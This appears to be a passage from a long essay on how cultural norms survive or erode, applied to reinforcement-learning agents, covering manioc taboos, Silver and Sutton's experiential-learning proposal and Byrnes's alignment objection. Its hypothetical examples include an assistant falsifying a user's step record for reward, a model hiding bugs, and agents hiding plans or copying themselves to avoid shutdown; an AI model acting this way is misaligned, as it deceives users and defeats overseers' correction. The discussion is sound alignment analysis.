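Henrich may underestimate what manioc cooks know. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they make the food less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait depends on faith in tradition, and it takes time but little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, who had done most of the research on Tukanoan manioc, whether the wait affected the taste. She replied that waiting gives the bread a slightly sour flavour and a better texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer.

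That preference may itself come from culture, as Mercier and Morin admit. They suggest testing this by having people from several cultures compare bread made with and without the wait. Wherever the preference comes from, it gives the cook an immediate reward for waiting, which also protects her family years later. A reward learner that liked this bread would therefore keep the wait without knowing about cyanide.

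People's reasons for a practice can also differ from the reasons it works. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, found that Tukanoan women choose manioc varieties mainly by the food they want to make, but people may grow such toxic varieties because they yield more. *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit* reports that women in rural Cambodia explained 69 per cent of their food avoidances around childbirth by the mother's health and only 4 per cent by tradition. These women evidently did not think they were following rules blindly, although their explanations may be wrong.

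Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues (2019) tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the experiment. French students adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. They worked in 14 chains of five people, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. The average speed on the final try rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. But scores on a test of how the wheel worked did not improve along the chain. The first and fifth students both averaged about 4.5 right answers out of ten, which was better than guessing.

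In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but speeds rose at about the same rate. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two relevant factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tried fewer kinds of wheel and learned less about the other factor.

Olivier Morin, who had also questioned the manioc case, called the experiment clever but objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He pointed out that the students had avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every way. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part. A study of bow-making among Hadza hunters, discussed in *Cultural evolution* (2021), supports a similar middle position, that sophisticated technology can develop without people fully understanding how it works.

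The wheel experiment is weaker evidence about opaque norms because students saw the wheel's speed after every try. A reinforcement learner could improve the wheel in the same way, but neither the learner nor the students could use this method to discover a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### Useless and harmful traditions

A learner that never drops a norm also keeps the bad ones. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that many societies have practices that harm their own members, and that a custom's survival does not prove it is useful.

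Some of the Fijian taboos seem to be mistakes. About a fifth of women avoided pork or other meat from land animals, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like the toxic moray. Women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority about other foods 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the rest. Henrich and Henrich suggest that these women had been taught less clearly and had extended the moray taboo by analogy.

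Elsewhere, taboos may do harm. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that mothers in Indonesian fishing households kept fish from young children because they believed it caused allergies or upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32 per cent of mothers ate fish when their child did not, so these children missed a nutritious food. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms* reports that pregnancy taboos in rural Ghana usually do not match medical advice on nutrition. A learner rewarded partly for children's growth might improve on such traditions by trial and error.

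Other rules benefit whoever can impose them. *Food taboos* describes groups in Papua New Guinea that forbid women to eat fresh meat and some fruits, and notes that parts of society tend to guard exclusive rights to certain foods. The rule against fresh meat is tied to a belief that traps will fail if a menstruating woman eats an animal caught in one. People who give up the food may see no benefit to themselves because there is none. As the University of Notre Dame essay points out, cultural evolution favours practices that help people survive and reproduce, which are not always the most moral or truthful ones.

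### Costs inside an episode, benefits outside it

Many norms that people want AI systems to keep can disadvantage a learner during an *episode*, a single attempt at a task that ends with a reward. The benefits of these norms come mostly outside the episode.

| Norm | Possible cost within the episode | Benefit outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Reporting a failure earns nothing, while hiding it might get past a weak check | Users don't rely on faulty work and can trust later reports |
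| Keeping to what was authorised | The agent has to ask for permission or leave the task unfinished | Owners can predict what the agent will do and limit any damage |
| Leaving others' property alone | The agent can't use another team's files or computing time | The other team keeps working without interruption |

The purposes of these norms are well known, unlike the purpose of the steps that remove cyanide from manioc. Human text often explains why lying and stealing do harm, and a language model can repeat those explanations. But an RL update strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, even if the model could explain what was wrong with it. So if the reward doesn't account for a norm's purpose, the norm is as vulnerable as one whose purpose is unknown.

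R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example of how a norm can erode when the reward does not measure readability. Staying in one language matters far less than honesty, so the example does not show how easily a more serious norm would erode.

RL can erode a norm only if the model sometimes breaks it. A strong inherited habit of honesty makes violations rare, but one that occurred once in 100,000 answers would still have occurred about 53 times in R1-Zero's long training run. If the check caught those violations, they would get no reward and RL would not erode the habit. RL puts no such pressure on norms that don't lower the reward during training.

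Developers can also give a model something like people's tendency to over-imitate by adding a KL penalty, which discourages departures from inherited behaviour whether or not that behaviour has a visible purpose. Like over-imitation, the penalty preserves useless habits along with useful ones, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### What could protect such norms?

A longer horizon would help where the harm is only delayed, but not where it falls on people whose losses never enter the reward. If episodes lasted long enough for a user to discover a hidden bug, the reward could reflect the damage. But learners usually give later rewards less weight. One that discounts the future by 1 per cent per week would treat a loss of 500 points in ten years as a loss of less than three points today. The learner would also have to work out which of thousands of earlier actions had caused the loss.

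A learner with a better model of the world could predict harm it has never experienced, much as a chemist can measure the cyanide in a root without waiting for anyone to fall ill. For rare accidents, such predictions could replace thousands of bad experiences. But the learner would also be better at predicting which violations nobody will notice. If the reward penalises only detected violations, greater knowledge could make the learner better at avoiding detection.

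An explanation can help a learner understand an opaque norm and recognise when it doesn't apply, such as when the manioc is a low-cyanide variety. But the explanation has to be true. In Kiribati, people say that a baby will be bald if its mother eats octopus during pregnancy, according to *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati*. A learner that tested this claim would soon find it false and drop the rule, even if the rule had some other benefit.

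Some practices may depend on a false explanation. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to look for caribou by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder bone. Henrich suggests this worked because the cracks were more or less random, so the caribou couldn't learn to avoid the hunters' usual places. Hunters who learned that the cracks didn't show where the caribou were would probably have gone back to their favourite spots. A learner that understood why randomness helped could still choose places at random.

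People who understand a norm may still break it when doing so brings an immediate reward. A reader of Mercier and Morin's article cites an outbreak of paralysis that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in Mozambique in 1981. The farmers there knew their cassava needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government offered record prices for processed cassava, so the farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate the roots raw from the fields.

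An explanation preserves a norm only if the learner cares about what the norm protects. Henrich's imagined mother would keep the long process if she knew about the cyanide, because she wants her children to be healthy. A model can know that a bug will harm users and still learn to hide it if training repeatedly rewards hiding it. Explanations also weaken norms that should be dropped. If a rule exists to reserve the best food for one group, a truthful explanation gives everyone else a reason to break it.

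## Can rewards from the environment supply an agent's values?

If an agent keeps a norm only when it cares about what the norm protects, then training it by reward requires a reward that makes it care. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter written for an MIT Press book, proposes basing rewards on what happens after an agent acts, such as whether a patient sleeps better or a student passes an exam. Most of the chapter is about how AI could surpass human ability, but it also sketches a way to steer such agents towards what people want.

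### Agents that learn from experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with a clear score but did not carry over to open-ended real-world problems. In the era of human data, language models learned a huge variety of tasks but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience to combine the breadth of language models with the discoveries of a program like AlphaZero.

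They argue that this change is necessary because AI companies have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human text that could improve a strong model. Artificial examples produced by a fixed procedure can't replace that text, because the agent will outgrow the procedure. An agent's own experience becomes more informative as the agent improves and attempts harder things.

| Feature | Systems trained on human data | Experiential agents |
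|---|---|---|
| Streams | Short conversations, with little carried over from one to the next | One continuous life, with goals that may be years away |
| Actions and observations | Text from a user and text in reply | Sensors, computer programs and laboratory equipment as well as conversation |
| Rewards | People's opinions of what the system did | Measurements of what happened as a result |
| Planning and reasoning | Imitation of human reasoning | Predictions of what an action will cause, possibly not in human language |

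A health assistant of this kind might track a user's sleep, diet and activity for months through a wearable device. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would use a world model to predict how her heart rate and sleep would change and what she would say. It could recommend something that made her feel worse for a week if it expected her to be healthier in a year.

### Judging an action before or after its effects

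Silver and Sutton's main complaint about current training is that it relies on human "prejudgement". An expert rates a health assistant's advice without knowing whether anyone who followed it got healthier, so the assistant can't learn a strategy that works better than the expert realises. A human expert scoring AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol move by move, for example, might well have marked down its 37th move, but AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won.

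A *grounded reward* comes from the consequences of an action in the environment. A health assistant's reward might depend on resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. An agent working on global warming might be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. An agent designing materials could get its reward from a simulator that calculates their strength.

Silver and Sutton also count people's reports as grounded if they describe an effect. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe is prejudging it. They add that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. A person's opinion can therefore be a grounded reward if they form it after the effect occurs.

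By this standard, some ratings that companies already collect are grounded. A programmer who has used a model's code for a week can report what it did rather than guess from reading it. Many ratings are only partly grounded. If a user likes an answer because it was reassuring, her rating is good evidence of how it made her feel but weak evidence of whether the advice was sound.

A grounded reward can also be bad. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales and likes, and a website that maximises likes might do so by making people angry. Grounding ensures that the reward depends on something that actually happened, but somebody still has to decide whether more of it would be good.

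### The echo chamber

To show what is wrong with imitation, Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on human thought from different periods. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People replaced earlier explanations by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton say that an agent that can't test ideas against the world in this way becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

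The argument for learning from experience is strongest for questions that existing text can't answer, such as whether an untested drug works. It is weaker for mathematics, where someone can prove a new theorem from old ones without observing anything. Silver and Sutton's example from mathematics, AlphaProof, learned from human proofs before it practised with a proof checker. This supports adding experience to what a system inherits, but gives no reason to discard the inheritance.

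An agent can learn from experience how its actions affect people, but its reward determines which of those people matter. An agent trained on the writing of 2,000 years ago would probably take slavery for granted as well as misunderstand physics. Experiments could correct its physics, but no instrument measures whether slavery is wrong. Enslaved people could report how much they suffered, but their reports would change the agent's behaviour only if its reward took them into account. If the reward came from slave owners' satisfaction, more experience would make the agent better at running a plantation.

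### Is one reward enough?

In 2021 Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposed in *Reward Is Enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising a reward. They argued that even a simple goal requires many skills if the environment is complicated enough. An animal that only wanted more food would do better if it could see, remember where it had buried food, predict the weather and outwit its rivals.

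This *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is about ability. If it is true, an agent rewarded for profit and another rewarded for exam results could both become generally intelligent, but they would use that intelligence for different ends. Learning to understand people might help both. A con artist also has to understand people, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect an agent with social skills to care about anyone.

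Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing one fixed signal doesn't seem to produce an assistant that people can direct towards whatever they want. They propose learning the reward function instead. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number as the reward. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. She could then say how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust the combination.

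### The fitness example in numbers

The simplest version of such a reward is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*<sub>heart</sub> × *H* + *w*<sub>sleep</sub> × *S* + *w*<sub>steps</sub> × *T*

where *H* is the fall in the user's resting heart rate in beats per minute, *S* is the change in her sleep in hours per night, and *T* is her extra steps per day in thousands. At the lower level, the assistant looks for the plan with the highest *R*. At the upper level, the system looks for weights that lead the assistant to plans the user rates highly.

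Suppose only four plans are possible, with these invented figures:

| Plan | *H* | *S* | *T* | *R* with all weights at 1 | *R* with sleep weight at 6 | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short daily walks | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Long runs late at night | 3 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Daily runs that slowly damage a knee | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| False entries in the step record | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

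With equal weights, the assistant recommends long runs late at night. The user soon feels exhausted and rates the plan 3, so the system gives sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind. It works because the user feels the harm quickly and can tell what caused it.

But once the weight on sleep is above 2, the assistant earns more reward by adding false steps to the record than by recommending late runs. The user sees how far she has apparently walked, feels proud and gives a rating of 9. If the weight on sleep were above 10, the assistant would recommend the short walks, which are the best plan for her. But she would rate them only 8, so a system trying to raise her rating would avoid setting the weight that high.

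If the developers prevent the assistant from changing the record, it will recommend the daily runs instead. She also rates these a 9, until her knee starts to hurt years later. As with badly prepared manioc, the harm appears too late for her feedback to prevent it.

Her feedback would also miss harm to other people. The assistant might reserve every convenient slot at the gym so that she never had to wait. She would be delighted, but the system would not collect ratings from the members who could no longer get in. Asking her more often would not help, because she would still honestly say she was satisfied.

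### Where the values come from

In this design, the measurements are only evidence about what the user wants. A low resting heart rate often indicates fitness, but certain drugs lower it too. The weights are more like values, because they determine how much sleep is worth giving up for exercise. But they change whenever a different combination would please the user more, so her satisfaction is the final standard.

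In a footnote, Silver and Sutton similarly write that one could view grounded human feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, and signals from the environment as an intermediate reward that helps the agent achieve it. So the environment does not supply the ultimate goal. People still judge the agent, but they judge results instead of individual actions, and the agent uses measurements to guide its actions between judgements. This could be a large practical advantage, since a few ratings might guide thousands of decisions.

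The developers also build in their own values when they decide which measurements the system can use, whose ratings it collects and how long it waits before asking for them. If they collect no information about what happens to the other gym members, no choice of weights can make the assistant take those members into account.

Even a good reward is different from the values of the agent that learns from it. Suppose the assistant earned all its rewards by giving honest advice that worked. It might have come to care about the user's health, about pleasing her or about getting good figures into the record. These motives would lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later, for example if the assistant found that it could edit the record. Safety researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended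 behaviour in other situations.

### What Silver and Sutton say about safety

Near the end of the essay, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, so they must be very trustworthy. They also expect such agents to become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

They think that learning from experience could make AI safer in other ways. A fixed system may go on doing something that no longer works after a pandemic or a breakdown, whereas a learning agent can adapt. It could also notice that people are worried or distressed and change its behaviour. They apply this to the well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. In their design, signs of human concern would lead the system to change its reward before it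 got that far. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming them. They admit that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

This would help if people noticed a mistake while they could still change the reward. But an agent rewarded for causing less concern can succeed by either solving a problem or hiding it, as in the example of the false steps.

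Silver and Sutton also suggest that the physical world will slow AI's self-improvement, because real-world tests such as drug trials take time. That is plausible for medicine but much less reassuring for software or mathematics, where an agent can make many attempts quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in a few days.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the motivations of RL agents, replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves alignment technically unsolved. He meant that nobody, himself included, knows what reward function and training would produce a very capable agent that did not want to harm people. He thinks this gap matters so much because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that future systems will learn mainly from experience.

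His argument starts with what an agent learns by watching people. Suppose it sees a man called Ahmed queue for an ice cream and get one. It now knows how to get ice cream and something about what Ahmed wants, but it has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. In the same way, it could learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind. Soldiers and hunters, for example, often understand very well what their targets are thinking and still attack them.

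In pretraining, by contrast, a language model that learns which word people usually write next also becomes more likely to write that word itself. It picks up people's habits, including habits of politeness and concern, without any reward for having them. Byrnes accepts, with several reservations, that the kindness of current language models is some evidence that they are not secretly hostile. He doesn't think anyone could draw the same conclusion about an agent whose motives came almost entirely from reward.

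In his view, people also learn by reward, and many do care about others. He explains this by innate social drives, which make it rewarding to be liked and to fit in. People imitate others selectively, and because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

A measurement of heart rate or profit contains nothing like these drives. If the agent's reward is the user's fitness, the plan with the highest reward might be to force her to exercise for the rest of her life. If a rule forbade causing distress, the agent would look for some other harmful plan that the rule didn't cover. Byrnes thinks learning the weights makes no difference if every combination of signals leads to a dangerous plan. He compares choosing among a hundred such signals to moving around in a hundred-dimensional snake pit.

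Making human feedback the overall objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote suggests, would not solve the problem either. The agent could get better feedback by pressuring the user, changing what she wants, or interfering with how the system records her answers.

### Why correction might stop working

Developers already find and fix many bad rewards. When an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by going in circles while its boat was on fire, its developers could change the reward and retrain it. Byrnes expects this approach to keep producing useful and profitable agents for some time, but to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to anticipate the correction. An agent that expects its developers to switch it off could hide its plans or copy itself elsewhere.

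Goal misgeneralisation could give an agent a reason to protect its goals from its developers, much as some people protect their goals from addiction. In many RL systems, the agent chooses plans by its value function, which can be wrong about things the agent has not tried. In Byrnes's example, a person refuses an addictive drug that would be rewarding, because becoming an addict conflicts with the person's present goals. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match their goals.

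In *Foom & Doom 2*, a fuller statement of the argument, Byrnes attributes some of the difficulty to developers writing reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Developers could instead have a language model score the agent against a plain description of good behaviour, but the agent might learn to exploit the language model's mistakes. Such a scorer would also bring human text back into the design, because the model's standard of good behaviour would come largely from what people have written.

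The objection depends on the claim that every combination of signals leads somewhere dangerous. Byrnes supports this claim with examples but does not prove it. For a weak assistant that can only send messages, short daily walks may be the best available plan. The danger increases with what an agent can do, since only an agent with power over someone can force her to exercise. Years of good results would therefore not refute the objection.

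### Possible answers to Byrnes

One way to limit the danger is to reward only short-term results. An assistant trying to improve the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over her life. Researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method meant to stop agents from learning effective long-term strategies that people don't understand. But Silver and Sutton see such strategies as a main benefit of learning from experience. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with them that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

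Another possible answer is that companies will have to solve the problem to make money, because nobody wants an assistant that falsifies its records. This gives them a strong incentive to fix failures that customers notice, but less reason to fix faults that appear only in situations they have never tested. Byrnes is most worried about those cases.

An agent that never stops learning might also correct its own mistakes. When it tries something new, the result becomes part of its experience, so unfamiliar situations would soon become familiar. Byrnes accepts this for most situations but makes an exception for actions that nobody can undo, such as an agent copying itself beyond its developers' control, because the agent would learn too late that this was a mistake.

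One reader who debated the question with him doubted that an agent could learn to care about the world through its own rewards. The reader thought that evolution and culture did most of the learning that makes people care about one another, and that each person's own learning adds only a little. For example, a person may refuse to hurt a rabbit even if a pill would immediately make them forget doing it, so the refusal can't depend on how they expect to feel afterwards. The reader concluded that an AI would also have to inherit its concern for people, either from its design or by imitation.

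Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through reward. Falls often killed our ancestors, so people evolved a fear of heights, and each person learns from that fear to stay away from cliffs. He also expects an agent to value whatever usually came just before its rewards. If it gets a reward when someone presses a red button, it may come to want the button pressed and have no interest in rewiring it. He thinks a reward that produces real concern for people probably exists, because some intelligent and ambitious people are kind. But such a reward would have to depend partly on what the agent was thinking, not only on the outcome. Nobody yet understands how human brains do this.

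So both think human kindness depends on something that existed before the individual began to learn, but they disagree about whether developers could build it into a reward. If developers can't, an agent that starts without human culture has nowhere to get it from.

### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to do without that culture. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining. This goes further than the 2025 essay, which predicted that agents would learn mostly from experience but allowed for some human data. In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*,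 Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

Investors are funding the idea through Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The British government has also invested through its fund Sovereign AI. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

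Three of the six cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar learned from recordings of human games before it improved by RL. A superlearner would have to learn without human examples like these, which its designers have relied on before.

Silver has said that the company wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. This describes what the system should be able to do, but not what values it should have. Without human data, people would still have to set the system's reward, but the system would not inherit the human habits that Byrnes considers mildly reassuring in language models. Although Silver has said that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, Byrnes complains that Silver has not backed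 this up with a reward function that others can examine.

Sutton's Oak Lab puts more emphasis on learning that never stops. Sequoia Capital reports that he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is approximate and needs constant updating. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton thinks the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop can fix this.

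Sutton and other colleagues had described that algorithm in *Nature* in 2024. They showed that standard networks gradually become worse at learning when they train on a long series of tasks, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. The result supports the idea of a network that can keep learning, but it is less direct evidence about whether the network remembers what it learned earlier.

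Sutton doubted in his interview with Patel that there are values everyone could agree on, and he seems less concerned than Byrnes with fixing an agent's values in advance. An agent's values are also harder to check if it never stops learning. Developers can test a fixed model before they release it and expect later copies to behave similarly. If each copy kept learning from its own user's rewards, developers might learn little from a test in January about how any copy would behave in June.

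## What norms arise among agents that learn from reward?

When agents that keep learning from their own rewards interact, what works for each one depends on what the others have learned, and the group can settle into ways of behaving that nobody planned. Some of these are *conventions*, each of which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and lasts because people follow it when others do. Drivers don't have to be forced to use the same side of the road as everyone else, since a driver who doesn't will soon crash. Other norms require people to give something up, as when a village forbids fishing in the spawning season. A group usually has to back such norms with *sanctions*, which are punishments or expressions of disapproval for those who break them.

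### Why separately trained groups clash

Two cyclists approach each other on a narrow path, and each can swerve left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. If the first cyclist swerves left with probability *p*, the second can expect to score *p* by swerving left and 1 − *p* by swerving right. When *p* is 50 per cent, the two choices have the same expected score. But if the first cyclist swerves left 52 per cent of the time, the second can expect 0.52 from left and 0.48 from right, so RL makes the second cyclist favour the left too. That gives the first cyclist a stronger reason to go left, and eventually both always do.

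If one pair of cyclists learns from reward to pass each other on the left, another pair that trains separately is just as likely to settle on the right. Each pair scores perfectly in training, but cyclists from different pairs collide half the time on average. With ten equally good options instead of two, strangers would fail nine times out of ten, and the training scores would still be perfect. Self-play in Go and chess avoids this problem because opponents don't need to agree on anything.

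*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reports the same effect in simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent placed in a group with the opposite convention scored lower than it had with its training partners.

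The number of possible conventions can grow quickly. In another of their tasks, a speaker was told which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Speakers and listeners from different training runs failed to communicate.

### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Because each hint uses a turn, partners do better if a hint has an agreed extra meaning. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents that train by self-play might, for example, use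 "blue" to tell a partner to play the card on the far left.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by each of four methods. They compared how each agent scored when paired with its training partner and when paired with the other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with strangers |
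|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play only with their training partners. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent that gave it and "play your second card" to the agent that received it.

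Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, *other-play*, with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which a stranger will match one time in nine, so the average score is 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both strangers can single out. Other-play leads agents to such choices by randomly relabelling the options for each partner during training. In Hanabi, one player's blue may be the other player's red, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

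The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives, which ends the game early, in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent was a strong baseline, because it averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

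Other-play requires designers to tell the program which features are interchangeable, and some codes survive the relabelling. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play also discourages agents from inventing arbitrary codes, but it doesn't teach them the ones people already use. For example, a self-driving car in Britain has to keep left, and it can't work that out from the symmetry of the road.

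### A few examples of the local custom

Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with this by giving the learner a few observations of the group it was going to join. Training then increased

expected reward + *λ* Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the learner would take action *a* in situation *s*. The sum covers the observed actions, and *λ* sets how much they count. In the traffic task, 20 observations, two from each driver, were enough to get the learner onto the correct side of the road. Imitating the same 20 observations without RL did not produce a competent driver. Imitation told the agent which convention to follow, and it learned to drive mostly from reward.

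Examples can also lead agents to a better convention than they would find alone. In another task, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or earn 5 points each by reaching a stag together. Agents that learned only from reward never ended up hunting together in any training run, because hunting earns nothing while the partner is still collecting plants. Agents that also saw a moderate number of examples from hunters often learned to hunt, but the researchers had to create those hunters by changing the rewards. All the examples in these experiments came from other trained agents, so it is uncertain whether human habits, which are less consistent, would be as easy to pick up.

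### Diplomacy with people

Human habits mattered in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Only one player can win outright, but players who can't hold off a rival alone have to help each other. A player's support for another's attack counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players aren't allowed to talk, so allies have to guess each other's plans.

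*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA averaged 87 per cent of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The researchers then tested it in the full game with SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, by putting one program among six copies of the other. An equal share would be 14.3 per cent.

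| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| RL from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| RL from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played well with copies of itself but was below average among human-like players, and did even worse among copies from another training run. The program that started from human play did much better among human-like players. It did best when its designers did not change the move suggestions it had learned from people and stopped training early.

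In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a way to train for longer. Their program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. The simulated players had penalties of different strengths, since some people rely more on habit than others. Diplodocus used only a weak penalty when choosing its own moves, so it predicted that the others would play much like people while it played mainly to win.

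The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. But three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

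Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from human games but had no penalty for departing from human play, and it moved away from human play as RL continued. Starting from human games was therefore not enough to preserve human conventions. Diplodocus stayed close to them because its penalty used a model of human play that never changed, whereas the reference model for R1-Zero's penalty did change.

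### A useful taboo and a pointless one

Conventions largely enforce themselves, but a learner has an immediate reason to break a taboo on tasty food that does harm much later. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) simulated this problem in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*. Groups of eight agents collected berries of 24 colours, and each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent began to get only 1 point from every further berry.

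Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the agent that fired and 35 from the one it hit. In groups with a taboo, an agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour, as seen by the others. Any agent that hit it then received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Groups without a taboo did not learn to avoid the poisonous berry. When the berry was taboo, agents first learned to punish those who ate it and then to stop eating it. They didn't need to discover that it was poisonous, because eating a berry worth 4 points is a bad choice once the chance of being punished and losing 35 points is above about 11 per cent. Punishment came soon enough after eating for agents to learn from it, whereas the poison's harm came too late. Food taboos in Fiji similarly protected women who had no experience of the taboos' benefits.

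The researchers gave other groups an additional taboo on a harmless berry. These agents broke more rules at first, which gave them more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than the groups with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and they were poisoned less often. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no group with two taboos did.

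Punishment lowered a group's total, though, by 20 points when an agent hit an offender and by 55 when it hit anyone else. The pointless taboo raised the group's total only in the middle of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), still concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general. Something similar might help explain why a harmless taboo, such as the one on freshwater eels in Fiji, can survive alongside useful ones.

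The simulation, not the agents, determined which berries were taboo, and it rewarded agents for punishing offenders. An agent that had not learned the poison's effects could not tell the useful taboo from the pointless one, and it would have enforced a taboo on the most nourishing berry just as readily.

### Learning what the group punishes

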